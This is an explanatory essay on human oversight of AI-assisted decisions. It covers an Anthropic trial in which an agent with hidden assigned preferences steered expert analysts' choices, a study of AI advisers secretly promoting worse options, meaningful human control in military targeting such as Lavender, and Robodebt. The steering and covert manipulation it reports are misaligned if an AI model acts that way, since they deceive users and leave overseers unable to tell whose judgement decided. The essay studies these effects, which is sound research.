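The Home Office's evaluation could not establish how often an AI summary changed an asylum decision, because nobody gave caseworkers different summaries of the same interview and compared their decisions. In October 2026 three researchers published a test of this kind on professional data analysts. Two work for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the third took part in its fellowship programme.

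In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin secretly varied which options an AI agent favoured, to test whether experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. An agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, such as writing code and running it. Anthropic's summary of the trial, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), begins with the usual assumption that the experts do still make those decisions.

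### The farm advice programme

The researchers recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, which means using data to estimate what effect something had. Each advised the board of Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members. About 40 per cent of members had joined the service, and the board wanted to know whether to extend it to every farm or end it. The board had set a threshold of about a 3 to 4 per cent rise in productivity, but had not said how to measure productivity.

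The analysts worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They had to make four choices before giving the board an estimate, each between two options that a competent analyst could defend. For example, they could measure yield per hectare, which makes sense if land is scarce, or yield per dollar of operating cost, which makes sense if money is.

| Choice | Options | Analysts who chose the agent's side |
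|---|---|---|
| **Measure of productivity** | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92 per cent |
| **Weighting** | Every farm counts equally, or bigger producers count more | 90 per cent |
| **Method** | Difference-in-differences, or levels adjustment | 82 per cent |
| **Farms covered** | Those that joined, or the whole membership | 81 per cent |

Difference-in-differences compares the change in productivity on farms that joined with the change on farms that did not. Levels adjustment compares the two groups' productivity directly and adjusts statistically for other differences between them. The percentages come from 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese press account that is sensational in tone but detailed about the results.

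For each analyst, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour on each of these choices and on the final recommendation. The agent had hidden instructions to treat that option as its own view, raise it at the right moment and make the best case the data supported. It was not allowed to lie, invent data or hide awkward results, and it could change its position if the evidence clearly went against it.

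### From 86 per cent to 72 points

Across the four analytical decisions, analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86 per cent of the time. A coin toss had determined which option that was, so without any influence from the agent they would have chosen it about half the time. The 86 per cent figure overstates the agent's effect, since some analysts would have chosen the same option anyway. Herdagdelen and colleagues therefore calculated a "flip rate", which is how much more often analysts chose an option, such as yield per hectare, when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. Averaged over the four decisions, the two rates were roughly 86 and 14 per cent, a difference of 72 percentage points.

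The two figures are consistent if nobody rejects an option merely because the agent recommends it. In 72 decisions out of 100, the analyst would have chosen whichever option the coin assigned the agent to recommend. In the other 28, the analyst would have made the same choice regardless, and the recommendation matched that choice by chance in half of them. Adding those 14 to the 72 gives 86 decisions in which the analyst's choice matched the agent's recommendation.

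The researchers had registered four questions, committing publicly to how they would answer them. The p-value in the table is the probability of finding an effect at least as large as the one observed if the agent's preference made no difference.

| Registered question | Effect of the agent's preference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Which analytical option did the analyst choose? | 72 points | below 0.001 |
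| Which policy did the analyst recommend? | 17 points | 0.069 |
| Did the analyst recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate? | 23 points | 0.110 |
| Did the analyst abandon a side they had already taken? | 53 points | below 0.001 |

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 72-point effect runs from 60 to 83, so even the lowest plausible value is large. The effect on the final recommendation was not statistically significant. According to 新智元, 54 per cent of analysts recommended extending the service when the agent favoured extending it, against 36 per cent when it favoured ending it. With only 50 people, the trial was too small to tell whether that gap was a real effect or chance. The same is true of the 23-point result, which concerns analysts who, for example, recommended extending the service despite estimating a gain of 1 per cent.

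The result on changing sides is based on 38 cases in which an analyst stated a preference before the agent did. Analysts switched in 60 per cent of the cases where the agent disagreed with them and 6 per cent of those where it agreed. One of these analysts had spent more than 40 minutes reading the material and writing a plan. When the agent argued for changing two parts of the plan, the analyst typed, "Okay, let use you recomendation."

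### How the small choices settled the large one

By influencing analytical choices, the agent can change an analyst's final recommendation without mentioning it, so the 17-point result does not show that the recommendation was mostly the analysts' own. Each choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, and the board's threshold was only 3 to 4 per cent. Suppose that measuring yield per hectare on the farms that joined gives a gain of 5 per cent, and measuring yield per dollar across the whole membership gives 2 per cent. An analyst who uses the first measure will recommend extending the service, and one who uses the second will recommend ending it.

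Herdagdelen and colleagues checked this by trying to predict the recommendations from the four analytical coin flips alone. Among analysts who recommended extending or ending the service, they predicted 82 per cent correctly. Always guessing the more common answer would have been right 61 per cent of the time. The researchers had not registered this analysis, and the 21-point improvement amounts to at most about ten recommendations in a trial of this size. The result is suggestive, and the arithmetic of the threshold makes it plausible.

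A minister who receives a finished estimate is worse placed than these analysts, who at least saw the choices. By the time the paper arrives, someone has already decided how to measure success, and the recommendation may follow almost automatically. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) points out that reviewing the minister's paper for mistakes won't help, because neither option is a mistake.

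### Why agreement rates mislead

Suppose a minister decides 100 files and an adviser makes a recommendation on each. In 90 files the facts clearly favour one answer, and the other 10 are close. A minister who judges alone will agree with a competent adviser on the 90 clear files and, by chance, on about five of the close ones, for a total of about 95. A minister who always defers will agree on all 100, so the two records look almost the same.

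If the adviser's recommendations are then reversed in the 10 close files, and the files themselves stay the same, the minister who judges alone makes the same 100 decisions as before. That minister still agrees with the adviser on 95 files, because five new disagreements replace the five old ones. The deferring minister still agrees on all 100 but has reversed 10 decisions. Neither agreement rate has changed, so the difference between the ministers shows only in their decisions, and only because the advice changed while the facts did not.

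A department could use the trial's method to test a minister, tossing a coin to choose the recommendation on each close file, since a minister shown the same file twice is unlikely to decide afresh. A minister who judged ten files independently would have a 1 in 1,024 chance (0.5¹⁰) of matching every recommendation. The files would have to be old or invented, because the people affected by a real decision are entitled to the department's honest advice. A minister who knew about the test might read more carefully than usual.

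The trial contained no bad recommendations, so it couldn't test the analysts on the 90 clear files. It gives good evidence of whose judgement settled the close choices, but doesn't show whether these analysts would have caught the agent in an error. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes a different experiment, in which Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues gave AI advisers a hidden aim of promoting a worse option. The 233 participants faced everyday problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker or recovering from a quarrel with a friend. Preferences shifted towards the worse options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones, yet at least three-quarters of participants still called these advisers helpful. The participants were not making professional judgements, but the experiment shows that people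 can follow not only a reasonable argument for one side but also bad advice, without noticing that it is bad.

### Persuasion and deference

After the task, the analysts explained in writing why they had chosen each option over the alternative. They could not reread their conversations with the agent, but they remembered most of their decisions correctly. Seventy-seven per cent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but 15 per cent mentioned the agent at all. Fifty-two per cent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Those who had followed the agent every time were about as confident (71 out of 100) as the rest (73).

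The 15 per cent figure is weak evidence that analysts were hiding the agent's role or had forgotten it. They were asked why they chose an option, and people who accept an argument normally answer that question by giving the argument, not by naming whoever suggested it. But the figure does show how little a written explanation reveals about influence. In Carrascalao, the judges could be suspicious of reasons that officials had drafted in advance. A court would have much less to go on if an analyst had written the explanation in their own words, even if every argument in it came from the agent.

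People also misjudge how much other people influence them. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with altered asking prices. The prices swayed both groups equally, but the estate agents largely denied it, while the students admitted it.

The analysts may have been persuaded by good arguments, which is not obviously deference. The agent was honest, and every option it recommended was defensible. On Raz's account, an authority's directive replaces a person's own reasons, but most of these analysts could give reasons for what they had done. Advice is meant to give people reasons to change their minds, and when two options are about equally good, even a slight reason is enough to choose sensibly between them.

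However, the analysts would have been just as open to the opposite argument if the coin had fallen the other way. A person can understand and accept a good case for yield per hectare without asking whether there is an equally good case for yield per dollar. This seems to have happened often. KIberblick reports that the agent rarely explained why a competent expert might choose differently, and that in 39 per cent of decisions the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. In 77 per cent of decisions, the agent stated its view before the analyst had stated one.

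Analysts can follow an agent in three different ways. An analyst who compares both options and is convinced by the agent's argument has taken advice. An analyst who types "let use you recomendation" without explaining why has probably deferred. Many of the others seem to have sincerely believed a one-sided argument. They used their own judgement, but a coin flip had decided which case they heard. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open how many were persuaded and how many just went along. A further trial could have half the agents argue for both options. If the flip rate fell sharply with these agents, the one-sided presentation would explain much of the effect.

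Whether the agent persuaded the minister matters more to the legality of a decision than to its outcome. A minister who has actually weighed the agent's argument has done much of what the Australian judges required and has not acted under dictation, but the chemical works may still close because of how somebody configured the agent.

### How far the result reaches

According to KIberblick, 17 participants had already started when the researchers registered their plan, so early results could in principle have influenced it. The 72-point effect is too large for this to be much of a concern, but the late registration is a further reason for caution about the two weaker results.

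The analysts worked on one task with artificial data, and their work affected no real farmers. They knew the methods but were new to agriculture, and almost a third had two years or less of professional experience. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect. A sample of 50 is too small to show that these factors make no difference.

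None of the participants was a minister. The computational social scientist Jana Lasser thinks people are easier to influence when a task matters less to them and when the influence does not conflict with their biases. *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?* (Lasser, 2026) describes the farm task as relatively low-stakes and fairly value-neutral. If Lasser is right, a minister who has campaigned for years against industrial pollution would be harder to influence on the chemical works than an analyst was on the weighting of farms. But ministers decide many things they have never campaigned on, usually in less than an hour and with less training in the subject, so the effect on them could be larger.

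Ordinary agents take sides even without secret instructions to do so. When the researchers ran an agent with no assigned preference, it chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. An ordinary model would push all analysts the same way, whereas the trial's coin flips gave different analysts different advice. IT之家 reports the researchers' warning that many teams using the same model could produce a false consensus.

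The trial also shows why governments will want to use such agents anyway. Eleven further analysts chose to work without AI. Six of them made serious errors of method or coding, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent. The eleven also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes instead of 65. This group is very small, and people who chose to avoid AI may differ from the rest in other ways. But if a ministry banned agents to protect its officials' independence, their judgements might be more independent and also rest on more errors.

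A larger gap is that no group worked with a human colleague who argued for an assigned side, so the trial can't show whether people defer to AI more than they would to a persuasive person.

### Earlier evidence from public administration

Older experiments did compare algorithmic advice with human advice. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), reports three experiments in the Netherlands that tested for automation bias. They examined whether people followed an algorithm's prediction more readily than the same prediction from a human expert, even when other information contradicted it. Participants did not do so in the first experiment (605 people), the second (904) or the third (1,345 civil servants).

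This suggests that much of the 72-point effect could come from receiving a confident recommendation, regardless of its source. The comparison is imperfect because the Dutch participants saw a prediction, while Claude Code argued for its recommendation in conversation and also did the work. Once an agent has written the code for one option, the other option is more trouble to choose.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also looked for what they call selective adherence, a tendency to follow advice more when it matches a stereotype about the person concerned. They found it in the second experiment, for both human and algorithmic advice, but not among the civil servants. The civil servants took part soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal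 had made them more alert to discrimination.

Selective adherence would make a minister's overall record even harder to interpret. A minister might question recommendations to grant licences to foreign-owned firms but sign every recommendation to refuse them. A coin-flip test should therefore compare the minister's responses to recommendations to grant and to refuse, and to recommendations about different groups of applicants.

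In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a survey of 41 policies, Ben Green argued more generally that people are mostly unable to do the checking these policies expect of them. As a result, he argued, the policies make flawed systems look safe and let agencies and suppliers shift the blame to the official at the end of the process. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that their proposed oversight works, and obtain public approval before they start.

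The farm trial supports part of this argument. The analysts had the competence and freedom to choose differently, which is most of what the British data protection regulator looks for in meaningful human involvement, yet they chose the agent's side 86 per cent of the time. But the trial gave reviewers no errors to catch, so it doesn't show that human review is useless. Green's demand for evidence is the more useful part of the argument for a government that has already decided to use agents. Such a government could measure the flip rate among its own officials before relying on their approval.

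### Showing the choices the agent did not make

Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) are trying to make these hidden choices visible in *Agentic Path Maps*. In their example, a teacher asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for a school group. The agent assumes that all the children live in the state and quotes the residents' price. The teacher checks the answer against the aquarium's website and finds nothing wrong, because the website does list that price.

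In the experiment, 48 people stated a belief about a question, saw analyses by an AI agent, and then stated their belief again. Some saw only one analysis, which had an extreme result, while others also saw analyses based on different reasonable choices. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the extreme result. Someone who starts at 2 per cent, sees a result of 10 per cent and ends at 6 per cent has moved half the distance, which gives a weight of 0.5.

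People who saw several analyses gave the extreme result less weight and ended closer to the middle of the range. People who did not see them rarely thought of alternatives themselves. Considering several analyses also took more mental effort, although some of it was useful effort spent understanding the problem. Showing nine analyses instead of three brought little further benefit.

*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested Sidecar, a chat window beside the main one that lists decisions the agent has made without being asked. The 16 participants noticed gaps in their own instructions that they would otherwise have found only in the finished work. Their mental workload also rose, especially when Sidecar raised issues too many steps ahead.

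A plain log of the agent's steps is a weaker remedy. A participant in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) complained that the agent listed what it had done but not why it had chosen one option over others. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) warns that asking users about every decision, such as whether to trust a particular source, would overburden them.

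For the chemical works, a department could tell the minister that the system recommends refusal if it gives most weight to cancer risk, and renewal if it gives more weight to the 200 jobs. Stephen Turner, who writes about data science, sets a similar standard for analysts in *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026). Before signing an analysis, Turner wants to be able to explain why its choices suit the question and how different choices might change the conclusion. The minister could also write down a provisional view before opening the recommendation. This takes a minute and gives officials something to compare with the final decision.

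These methods take time, and departments usually buy the system to save time. A department can spend that time on a decision to close a factory, but hardly on each of 400 routine renewals. Someone also has to choose which three alternatives the minister sees. If the department leaves that to the same model, it could present the option it would have recommended beside two weak ones.

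## Military targeting and meaningful human control

A minister can postpone a licence decision for a week to compare alternatives, but an officer approving air strikes may have less than a minute for each one. Campaigners against autonomous weapons therefore had to ask early on how much a human's approval means. They demanded meaningful human control, which requires that people's reasons actually govern what a system does and that people are responsible for it.

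### Where the demand came from

In March 2013 a British defence minister told the House of Lords that weapons systems would "always be under human control". The Ministry of Defence's doctrine was less firm. It described a drone that looks for targets and reports them to a supervisor, and said that letting the drone fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step". It concluded that this would be legal if the system properly assessed what the laws of war require.

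*Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British weapons-law campaign group Article 36, objected that the minister's promise was too vague. Somebody always sets some of a weapon's parameters, so even a drone that picked its own targets would be under human control in a loose sense. The group wanted meaningful human control over each individual attack. The people planning an attack would have to know about the area, the weapon's likely effects and why a particular target was suggested. A person would have to take a positive step to start the attack, and those responsible would have to answer for the outcome.

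The paper also explained why a machine should not apply the law by itself. Commanders must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they expect, and no formula determines when harm is excessive. Deciding that takes a moral judgement, like the choice between a cancer risk and 200 jobs. In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) added that control must be more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer".

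### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) observed that officials and engineers still had no detailed theory of meaningful human control. The paper built one from the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic who knows it is safe to go out and help a stranger, but cannot leave the house, lacks this kind of control because fear stops the reasons from having any effect. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but also lacks this control because the process behind their actions is not their own.

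Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the idea to partly automated processes. They treat the operators, the software and the interfaces that support decisions as one system, which must meet two conditions.

*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them, and would still have responded correctly if the facts had been different. Image software that learned to tell wolves from huskies fails this test. It gave good results only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

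*Tracing* means that the system's actions lead back to at least one person who designed, deployed or used it and who understands what it can do and what effects it may have. They must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. They need not have been in control at the last moment. A drunk driver, for example, may be unable to avoid a crash but is responsible for it because of the earlier decision to drink and drive.

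Either condition can fail while a person approves every action. Suppose most chemical works that lost their licences had thick files because neighbours had written to complain. A system trained on those cases learns to recommend refusal when the file is thick, and is usually right. It then recommends closing a works whose file is thick because 200 employees wrote to support it, and the minister signs. The system would have made the same recommendation if the works had been perfectly safe, and the minister did not notice this, so tracking has failed.

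Tracing fails if the engineers know about this weakness but assume the minister checks every file, while the minister expects to take the blame for mistakes but believes the system has weighed the evidence. In that case, no one both understands the system and accepts responsibility for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers and military commanders.

A person does not always have to approve each action to stay in control. Some critics of autonomous weapons insist that a person must decide on every attack shortly before it happens. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open the possibility that a commander could stay in control of a weapon that attacks on its own, if the commander understands it well and uses it only where it behaves as intended.

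### What officers said about Lavender

In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza for assassination. The article, *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had first-hand involvement with such systems.

According to the officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It had learned from data about known members and looked for people with similar characteristics. Anyone above a threshold became a potential target, and at its peak the system marked about 37,000 people.

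The army at first used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of its results by hand and found 90 per cent correct. The army then gave officers general approval to adopt Lavender's lists. Abraham reports that the army essentially asked them to treat each result as an order, and did not require them to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the system had marked someone.

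One senior officer, B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, checking only that it was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. He told Abraham that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". At that speed, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. A strike still depended on a separate estimate of how many civilians it would kill, but the officers said the army had set a fixed limit on civilian deaths for each strike on a junior target, at times as high as 15 or 20.

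The check could catch only one kind of mistake. B. said the most common error occurred when a Hamas member gave his phone to a son, an older brother or another man. A man's voice on that phone would seem to confirm the target.

The 90 per cent figure may also have overstated Lavender's accuracy for later strikes. B. said the army lowered the threshold on days without enough targets, and at times Lavender marked police officers and civil defence workers. People who qualify only under a lower threshold resemble known militants less closely, so the error rate among them was probably higher than in the original sample.

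### What the army denies, and what nobody has verified

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. In a statement to the Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is one. It described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people the army could attack. It also said that its directives and procedures require analysts to examine each target independently and a separate assessment of the military advantage and civilian harm expected from each strike.

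Where one of these accounts describes rules and the other describes practice, they can both be true. A directive can require an independent examination while an officer under pressure spends 20 seconds on it. The denial that any system makes predictions about people is harder to accept. In a 2023 lecture, the head of an Israeli military data science centre described a system that ranked people by their likeness to known militants, and +972 obtained footage and slides. The lecture is good evidence that the army had such a system. It is weak evidence of how officers used one in late 2023, because it described an operation in May 2021 and the speaker stressed that people made the final decisions.

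The account of 20-second approvals rests on anonymous testimony. Fortune (2024) could not verify it, and Dawn reported White House spokesman John Kirby's statement that the United States had not verified it either. According to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026), a new film draws on 24 anonymous members of Israel's military and intelligence services. The film adds many more witnesses, but it is not fully independent confirmation because Abraham also worked on it. It is unclear how many officers worked this way, for how long, and how many of the dead Lavender had marked by mistake.

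netzpolitik.org's *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, begins by stating that an analysis shows that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. Any such conclusion depends heavily on how officers used the system, and the IDF disputes accounts of that use.

### Applying the two conditions

If the officers' account is accurate, whether Lavender met the tracking condition depends on whose reasons count. It responded very well to commanders who wanted more targets, because they could get more by lowering the threshold. In the opinion essay *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, which accuses Israel of genocide, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that AI gave the country's leaders the means to do what they already intended. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful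 human control and still serve bad ends.

The law allows an army to target a person because he is a fighter. In the case of a man who had been given a militant's phone, the targeting process did not respond to that reason, since he would have died whether or not he was a fighter. The process therefore failed the tracking condition, which requires it to respond to such reasons, even though an officer approved the strike.

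Tracing may lead past that officer to the commander who authorised general use of Lavender after the sample check. If that commander knew that about one in ten of the people it marked were marked by mistake, and accepted responsibility for the deaths that would follow, the tracing condition is met. In that case, the complaint should be that the commander made a terrible decision, not that humans lost control.

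The testimony also raises the possibility that nobody met the condition, because the people who approved the strikes did not know about the system's weaknesses and those who did know did not feel responsible for the strikes. A source who worked with the data science team was troubled that the training data counted civil defence workers as Hamas operatives, which an officer with 20 seconds per target had no opportunity to learn. Another source, on his own initiative, added about 1,200 people to a system that tracked when targets were at home, and only later thought of it as a serious decision.

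Ben Daniel also points out that the laws of war examine attacks one at a time, so each strike can look defensible while nobody has to justify the total. The control over "individual attacks" in Article 36's wording does not solve this. A minister could face a milder version of the problem if each of 100 licence refusals had a respectable reason, but no one had decided that the department should close 100 works this year instead of 60.

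### Advice about going to war

Officers choose targets, but political leaders decide whether to fight. Toni Erskine, a professor of international politics at the Australian National University, has led research on how AI may affect that decision, including a 2024 collection of articles she edited with Steven Miller. She distinguishes machines that might respond to an attack by themselves from those that advise leaders on whether to use force.

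Erskine thinks advisory systems could weaken restraint even though leaders keep the final say. Leaders may come to see the machine as sharing responsibility for the choice, which makes a war easier to start. A precise forecast of an enemy attack may also make a first strike seem permissible. Mitja Sienknecht, another contributor, proposes assigning people "proxy responsibility" in advance for a system's contribution to such decisions, which is close to designing for tracing.

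Leaders have also gone to war on bad advice from humans. In 2003, American and British intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. An AI system instructed to look for contrary evidence might have helped if someone involved in the decision had been willing to consider it.

Governments have made their clearest promises of human control over nuclear weapons. In Lima in November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use them. Their statement is not legally binding, has no means of verification, and does not specifically address advice. The United States went further in its 2022 nuclear policy review, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision. Because it includes "informing", the promise covers the warning a president receives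 as well as the carrying out of the president's order.

That matters because a president may have only minutes to respond to a warning. Suppose an AI system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, and the chance of a real attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000. When the alarm sounds, the probability that the attack is real is (0.99 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.0001), or about 9 per cent. A president who has heard only that the system is "99 per cent accurate" could choose freely among the options on the screen, and so keep the promise made in Lima, while greatly overestimating the chance that the attack is real.

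In September 1983 a Soviet warning system signalled the launch of five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported it as a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles and partly because the system was new and he distrusted it. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning. Petrov understood the machine's limits and knew that the judgement was his, as the tracing condition for meaningful human control requires. A president with full legal power to ignore the warning, but without Petrov's knowledge, would have been much less likely to ignore it.

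### The talks in Geneva and American policy

In November 2026, governments met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. More than 100 states had pushed for new law, and seven, including Austria, Brazil and New Zealand, wanted to negotiate a treaty within a year. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) summarises the Guardian's report that the effort failed just before 5 am on 21 November after an all-night session.

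At UN talks on autonomous weapons, the parties agreed only "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might not be legally binding. The talks will continue until 2028, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to US and Russian opposition, and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also names both countries.

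American officials have long preferred the word "judgment" to "control". Under a 2023 Pentagon directive, designers should let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". "Appropriate" is at least as open to interpretation as "meaningful", and the military decides how much judgment a particular weapon needs.

Even the treaty that most states wanted might not have covered a system like Lavender. The Geneva talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention, but an officer approved each of Lavender's targets.

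### Whether the idea works for advisers

Critics complain that "meaningful human control" is so vague that governments can all support it while meaning different things. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted that people had started to drop Article 36's words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether they wanted control over the whole weapon, its critical functions or each attack. Tracking and tracing make the idea more definite, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, try to turn tracking into design requirements for partly automated cars. But people can still disagree about whose reasons are relevant to tracking.

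That argument is easier to settle for a minister than for a weapon, because the statute names the office-holder and courts can work out from it what the minister must consider. If an AI system's summary left out a material fact, as the department's summary did in Peko-Wallsend, tracking would have failed by an existing legal standard.

Another objection, which Article 36's remark about pressing a button already answers, is that campaigners designed the idea for machines that act. A weapon may fire unless someone stops it, but a recommendation has no effect until the minister signs, so the minister might seem to be in control automatically. Article 36's 2013 paper also required information about why a target had been suggested, which matters only if something other than the operator made the suggestion. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count people and decision-support interfaces as parts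 of one system, so the minister's signature is inside the process they want to test.

A minister can be in control and still be badly advised. Suppose a laboratory contaminates its samples, the system reports the results correctly, and a minister who understands the system and has read the evidence closes a safe plant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would accept this, because they regard meaningful human control as necessary for good decisions but not sufficient. The objection is weaker when the system itself caused the bad advice by ignoring something important, because the minister then had less control than the signature suggested.

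### Questions for a minister with an AI adviser

Both conditions translate fairly directly into questions that a department can investigate before a minister relies on a system:

| Condition | Question | A way to find out |
|---|---|---|
| **Tracking** | Would the recommendation change if a legally relevant fact changed? | Add a serious solvent leak to a copy of an old file and run it again |
| **Tracking** | Would it stay the same if only something irrelevant changed? | Double the number of identical letters in the file |
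| **Tracking** | If the system missed a relevant fact, would the minister or an official notice? | Give them old files with summaries that omit one |
| **Tracing** | Who can explain what the system gets wrong, and how often? | Ask that person for examples before the minister signs |
| **Tracing** | Does the same person accept that they will have to answer for its mistakes? | Put their name on the submission |

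Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask that the person who can explain the system understand its capabilities and effects, but not necessarily its code. An official can gain this understanding by testing each new version.

They also argue that users should check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do. Their example is a pilot who must rely on a collision-avoidance system in an emergency, and so should make sure before take-off that it can be trusted or overridden. For a minister, this means asking how many recommendations will arrive each day and how long it takes to reject one. A minister who accepts a system that produces 300 recommendations an afternoon has already made the important decision, and can fairly be questioned about it when one of them turns out to be wrong.

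## Robodebt and the accountability gap

A name on a submission shows who should answer if a system turns out to be wrong. Many named officials and ministers worked on Robodebt, an Australian scheme that demanded money from welfare recipients between 2015 and 2019, yet in 2026 investigators were still deciding who was at fault. Because the scheme relied on an automated system, it is a natural test of the claim that nobody is answerable for harm done by machines. It is also unusually well documented, because investigators obtained the drafts, emails and legal advice behind it.

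### How averaging created debts

Australian unemployment benefit depends on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods, often a whole year. Robodebt divided each total evenly among the fortnights it covered, a method known as income averaging.

Suppose a shop worker earns A$26,000 between July and December, then loses her job. From January to June she correctly reports no income and receives A$600 a fortnight in benefit. The system spreads her A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights of the financial year, as if she had earned A$1,000 in each. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, someone earning A$1,000 should get only A$150 (600 − 0.5 × 900). The system calculates that the government overpaid her by A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights she received benefit, or A$5,850 in total. A 10 per cent penalty brings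 the demand to A$6,435, although she owes nothing.

Before Robodebt, the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, had for years compared its records with tax data to choose about 20,000 files a year for an officer to examine. The officer could ask the employer for exact pay dates. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the tax figure themselves, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) reprints the overview in which a Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, described these changes. Some people confirmed the annual total online because it was correct, and nobody warned them that the system would then average it.

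From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system. The Royal Commission knew of people who had died by suicide after the department claimed they owed money.

Ministers expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. In November 2019, in a case brought by a recipient named Amato, the Federal Court declared that averaged income could not by itself establish a debt. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. It settled a class action in 2020 with A$112 million in compensation, and agreed in 2025 to pay a further A$475 million after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence.

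### Who knew and who decided

The idea came from the compliance branch of Human Services in 2014, when its staff were under pressure to find savings. Two officials who developed it, neither a lawyer, relied on a section of the Social Security Act that allows averaging only in particular circumstances. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) records that in Human Services' own analysis that year, just over 95 per cent of the debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts officers calculated by hand.

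A separate department, Social Services, was responsible for benefits law. Its lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the Act. In February 2015 officials therefore told ministers in an executive minute that the plan would need legislation. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, signed the minute on 20 February, agreeing that the departments should develop the plan and consider the necessary changes to the law.

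Eleven days later, officials had a draft cabinet proposal with the opposite advice. They had removed any mention of averaging, written that no legislation was necessary, and promised "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". A cabinet committee approved the plan on 25 March.

Before the online system existed, people had therefore already made the harmful choice to treat a recipient's silence as proof of a debt. In 2015 staff ran a version of the scheme by hand, and they also relied on the tax figures when recipients didn't reply. Only about 40 per cent of people in the pilots made contact, so officials could have predicted that most of the planned reviews would produce unreliable debts. Automation let the department repeat the error on a scale that its officers could not have managed by hand.

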